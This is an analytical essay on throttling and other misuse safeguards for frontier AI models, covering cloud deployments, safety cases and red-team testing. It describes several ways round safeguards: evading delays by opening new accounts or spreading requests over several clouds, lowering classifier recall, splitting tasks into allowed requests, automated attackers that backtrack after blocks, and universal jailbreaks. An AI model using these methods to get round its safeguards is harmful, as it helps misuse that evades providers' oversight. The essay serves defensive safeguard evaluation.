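Anthropic found that its tests of cybersecurity ability consistently triggered Fable 5.1's classifiers, so Fable 5.1 scored nearly the same as Opus 4.8 on those tests. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so the difference between them would disappear if someone stole the weights from a server running Fable 5.1.

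Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes for people to review. Anthropic offers Claude Security to all Claude Enterprise customers, including those without direct access to the model. The same weights can therefore support services with very different risks.

A service can also change while its model stays the same. After Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that changed what the service blocked. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may change again in response to feedback or experience. A company could strengthen or weaken a throttling system just as easily.

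### One model on several clouds

Companies can use Fable 5 through Anthropic's platform or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Amazon hosts and manages its platform, Bedrock, and Google does the same for Vertex AI. With Microsoft, however, Anthropic runs the model while Microsoft handles identity and billing, according to documentation cited in *Clarification Need* (Meyer, 2026), a question on Microsoft's support forum.

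If each platform keeps its own record of flags, a sender with an account on three of them gets three sets of short delays. If the schedule allows ten flagged attempts in two days and one attempt in 200 succeeds, the sender's chance of getting a harmful answer in that time rises from 4.9% with one account to 14% with three. The platforms could prevent this by combining their records, but customers' data would then have to leave the platform they signed up with.

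Some of this sharing began with Fable 5. For earlier Claude models on Bedrock, requests and answers stayed inside Amazon's systems. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to let Amazon send their requests and answers to Anthropic to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 there. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days for these models on every platform. This data could help Anthropic spot one sender on several clouds, but that doesn't mean the company adds up the sender's flags across them.

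Many companies, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use a model under these terms. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes a September change that will let eligible customers keep their data in a cloud environment they control. A delay schedule could still work, because it needs only the number and times of an account's flags. But somebody needs to read the text to check whether those flags were mistakes.

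Two OpenAI customers can use the same model under different safeguards because their contracts differ on data retention. Any customer may temporarily lose access over suspicious cybersecurity activity, but for organisations with zero data retention, OpenAI also checks individual requests and may return an error for a single suspicious one, even in the middle of a response. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but a company that can't read old conversations has more reason to act on each request as it arrives.

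### Operational and technical controls

People sometimes call throttling an operational control, meaning that it is part of running the service. NIST's glossary defines operational controls more narrowly, as security measures that mainly people, rather than systems, carry out. NIST uses "technical controls" for measures that a system carries out through its hardware, software or firmware.

By those definitions, an automatic rate limit and a delay that a program calculates from an account's flags are both technical controls. Having a staff member read the flagged requests and decide whether to close the account is an operational control. Many throttling systems would combine the two, for instance by automatically pausing an account until a person reviews it.

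The glossary also records that NIST has dropped these categories from its main catalogue of security controls, because it isn't always clear which category a control belongs to. You also can't tell from either label whether a control is copied along with the model's weights. A trained refusal and an automatic delay are both technical controls, but only the refusal remains in a copy of the weights.

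### Is safety a property of the model?

In 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that, with few exceptions, nobody can judge whether an AI model is safe without knowing how people will use it. Their essay in AI as Normal Technology, *AI safety is not a model property*, uses the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The text of a phishing email can look just like an ordinary message about a deadline. The harmful part is the web page or file, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

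Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must be mainly outside the model. They prefer defences at the point where an attacker uses the output, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. Anthropic similarly says that whether penetration testing and exploit development are legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing the work and with what authorisation. Its vetting programmes try to establish both before the model receives any request.

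Another of their examples is less convincing now. They wrote that information about making pathogens was already on the internet and that the laboratory work was the hard part. Anthropic now judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Better models have increased the risk, but knowing who is asking still matters.

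Their argument supports some forms of throttling more than others. They see monitoring as a possible safety advantage of closed models, because an analyst can study hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each one alone. Slowing the account gives the analyst more time. But a classifier that checks a phishing email has no more context than the model that wrote it, so it may not flag the email, and a delay that depends on the flag would never start. A limit on all of an account's requests would slow the phishing campaign whether or not the classifier flagged it.

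Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and that choosing between them takes skill. The best argument for refusals is that they work where throttling can't, such as on the first harmful request from a new account, when a delay schedule has barely started. A trained refusal also works on every cloud and, at least for a while, in a stolen copy.

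Narayanan and Kapoor agree that models should refuse to produce material that is harmful regardless of its use, such as sexual images of children. Slowing requests for such material would be a poor substitute for refusing them, since each output does harm.

A model may also be safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes this kind of argument from those that rest on safeguards. The model lacks the ability wherever its weights are run, although further training might add it. A provider that could show its model was no help with a particular crime would have no safety reason to throttle requests about it.

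### How attackers' time enters a risk estimate

Developers sometimes justify releasing a model with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer. It covers people with little expertise and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

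They estimate the expected harm per year as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of such projects each year, D the average damage if one succeeds, p(t) the chance of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) the distribution of how much time people will invest. The integral multiplies the chance of success at each length of time by how common it is, and adds up the results.

Safeguards reduce the risk by making the same progress take longer. Suppose someone without safeguards in the way can get Q answers a day, and that getting past the safeguards for r answers takes an extra time E(r). Then

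p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

where p_with and p_without are the chances of success with and without safeguards.

Take a project that needs 100 answers. At five answers a day it takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards takes half a day per answer, it takes 70 days, and without any AI model it takes 120. Imagine ten projects a year, each causing damage of 1,000 units if it succeeds, and a 10% chance of success for anyone who works to the end:

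| Situation | Time needed | Share willing to invest it | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 120 days | 5% | 50 |
| Model without safeguards | 20 days | 60% | 600 |
| Model with safeguards | 70 days | 15% | 150 |

The model adds 550 units of expected harm without safeguards and 100 with them. The developer would compare the 100 units with the risk it is willing to accept.

The developer measures the extra time by paying a red team, a group of testers who try to get past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing account bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. In the main test, testers keep their accounts but learn when they would have lost them, and the developer adds time to their results. A second red team tries to get new accounts despite identity checks, which shows how much time to add.

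A provider could test delays in the same way. Suppose a new account takes 20 minutes to open, and the provider uses the one-second doubling schedule with a one-hour cap. A sender could make nine flagged attempts on one account, with about four minutes of delays between them, and then open another. Each attempt would take less than three minutes on average instead of up to an hour.

The provider shouldn't count all waiting time as effort, because a sender can sleep through a long delay. If it counts eight hours of waiting the same as eight hours of rewording requests, it will overestimate how many people the delay discourages.

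Clymer and colleagues also consider what happens if someone finds a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for almost any request. Their hypothetical developer has a month to respond. In one simulation with example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a month was enough. They acknowledge that a month would be too long for harms that take only a few days, and that the estimate is highly uncertain.

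If the jailbreak also got past the classifier, delays that depend on flags would give the developer no extra time.

### What a safety claim about throttling must show

The UK AI Security Institute has published principles for evaluating safeguards, and Clymer and colleagues based their method on these principles. A developer first specifies the attacker and the harm, then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence about them, and makes the overall argument. The institute warns that safeguards may become less effective after release, when many more people can attack them.

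A provider that claims nobody can make more than ten flagged attempts in two days has to say which products the claim covers. OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards for its API differ from those for Codex, so testing one doesn't show that the other is safe. The claim also needs to cover access through other companies' clouds.

The provider also has to know the classifier's recall, because the claim doesn't cover attempts that raise no flag. If an attacker finds wording that lowers recall to 20%, ten flags correspond to about 50 attempts, and the chance of at least one success rises to about 22% if one attempt in 200 works. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers scored nearly perfectly on its own test of harmful cybersecurity requests, but it doesn't expect them to withstand every deliberate attack.

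Evaluators need the exact delay schedule, including the maximum delay, the decay and the number of requests an account may have open at once. The provider could share these numbers in confidence. "Exponentially increasing delays" is too vague, because a low maximum would make the claim false.

Whether "nobody" is accurate also depends on how the provider links accounts. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* explains that safety identifiers do not carry over between APIs or sessions, so a developer who already sends one with ordinary requests has to send it again for each Realtime API session. If the developer forgets, OpenAI may not be able to tell that both sets of requests came from the same person.

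The provider needs rules for what to do when it loses the flag counts and for whether to release or block a response when a check times out. If the database that stores the counts fails and every account restarts at zero, accounts that repeatedly sent flagged requests go back to short delays. If the service instead gives everyone the longest delay, one database fault could stop most customers from working.

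The provider has to say who may change the settings. Clymer and colleagues include a separate claim that the safeguards will stay in place and keep working as long as the model is available. Throttling makes this harder to guarantee, because one employee could raise a limit for an important customer in a few seconds. The provider could require a second person's approval, record every change, and repeat the risk estimate for large ones.

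### Testing with safeguards on and off

Evaluators test a model without safeguards to learn what it can do, and with safeguards to learn what users can get it to do. Anthropic's tests of its latest model use several versions:

| Version | Safeguards | What a test shows |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful-only" version | None, not even trained refusals | What someone could do after removing the refusals |
| Mythos 5.1 | Trained refusals, with fewer restrictions around the model | What a vetted user could do |
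| Fable 5.1 | Trained refusals and the full classifiers | What an ordinary customer could do |

In one test without additional safeguards, Mythos 5.1 was given a set of known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and turned them into working exploits in 245 of 250 trials. If evaluators had tested only Fable 5.1, they would mostly have measured Opus 4.8, which answers when the classifiers flag a request. They could have wrongly concluded that the new model was no better at such work, even though anyone who stole its weights could run it without the classifiers.

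But a test without safeguards can't show how safe the public service is. To measure that, Anthropic uses an automated attacker that can call the protected model up to 400 times per session. The attacker learns when the classifiers block it and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5.

Anthropic also gives outside evaluators versions of its models with safety training, without it, or both. This is part of its framework for complying with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California law on AI transparency. It has separately promised the US government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, so that officials can test the two independently.

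Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests, or roughly 88 an hour. They found no universal jailbreak and did not get a complete working exploit from the model alone. In ten cases, they made some progress by splitting a task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow. Throttling flagged requests would have slowed these only if the classifier had flagged them by mistake.

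Testing at that speed measures how well the model and its classifiers resist attack, but not how much a strict delay schedule would add. If all 6,500 requests had been flagged on one account, the schedule that starts at one second and doubles up to a one-hour cap would have stretched the test to about nine months. To measure the effect of throttling, evaluators could have comparable teams attack the full service, some with delays and some without, and let all of them open new accounts as real attackers would.
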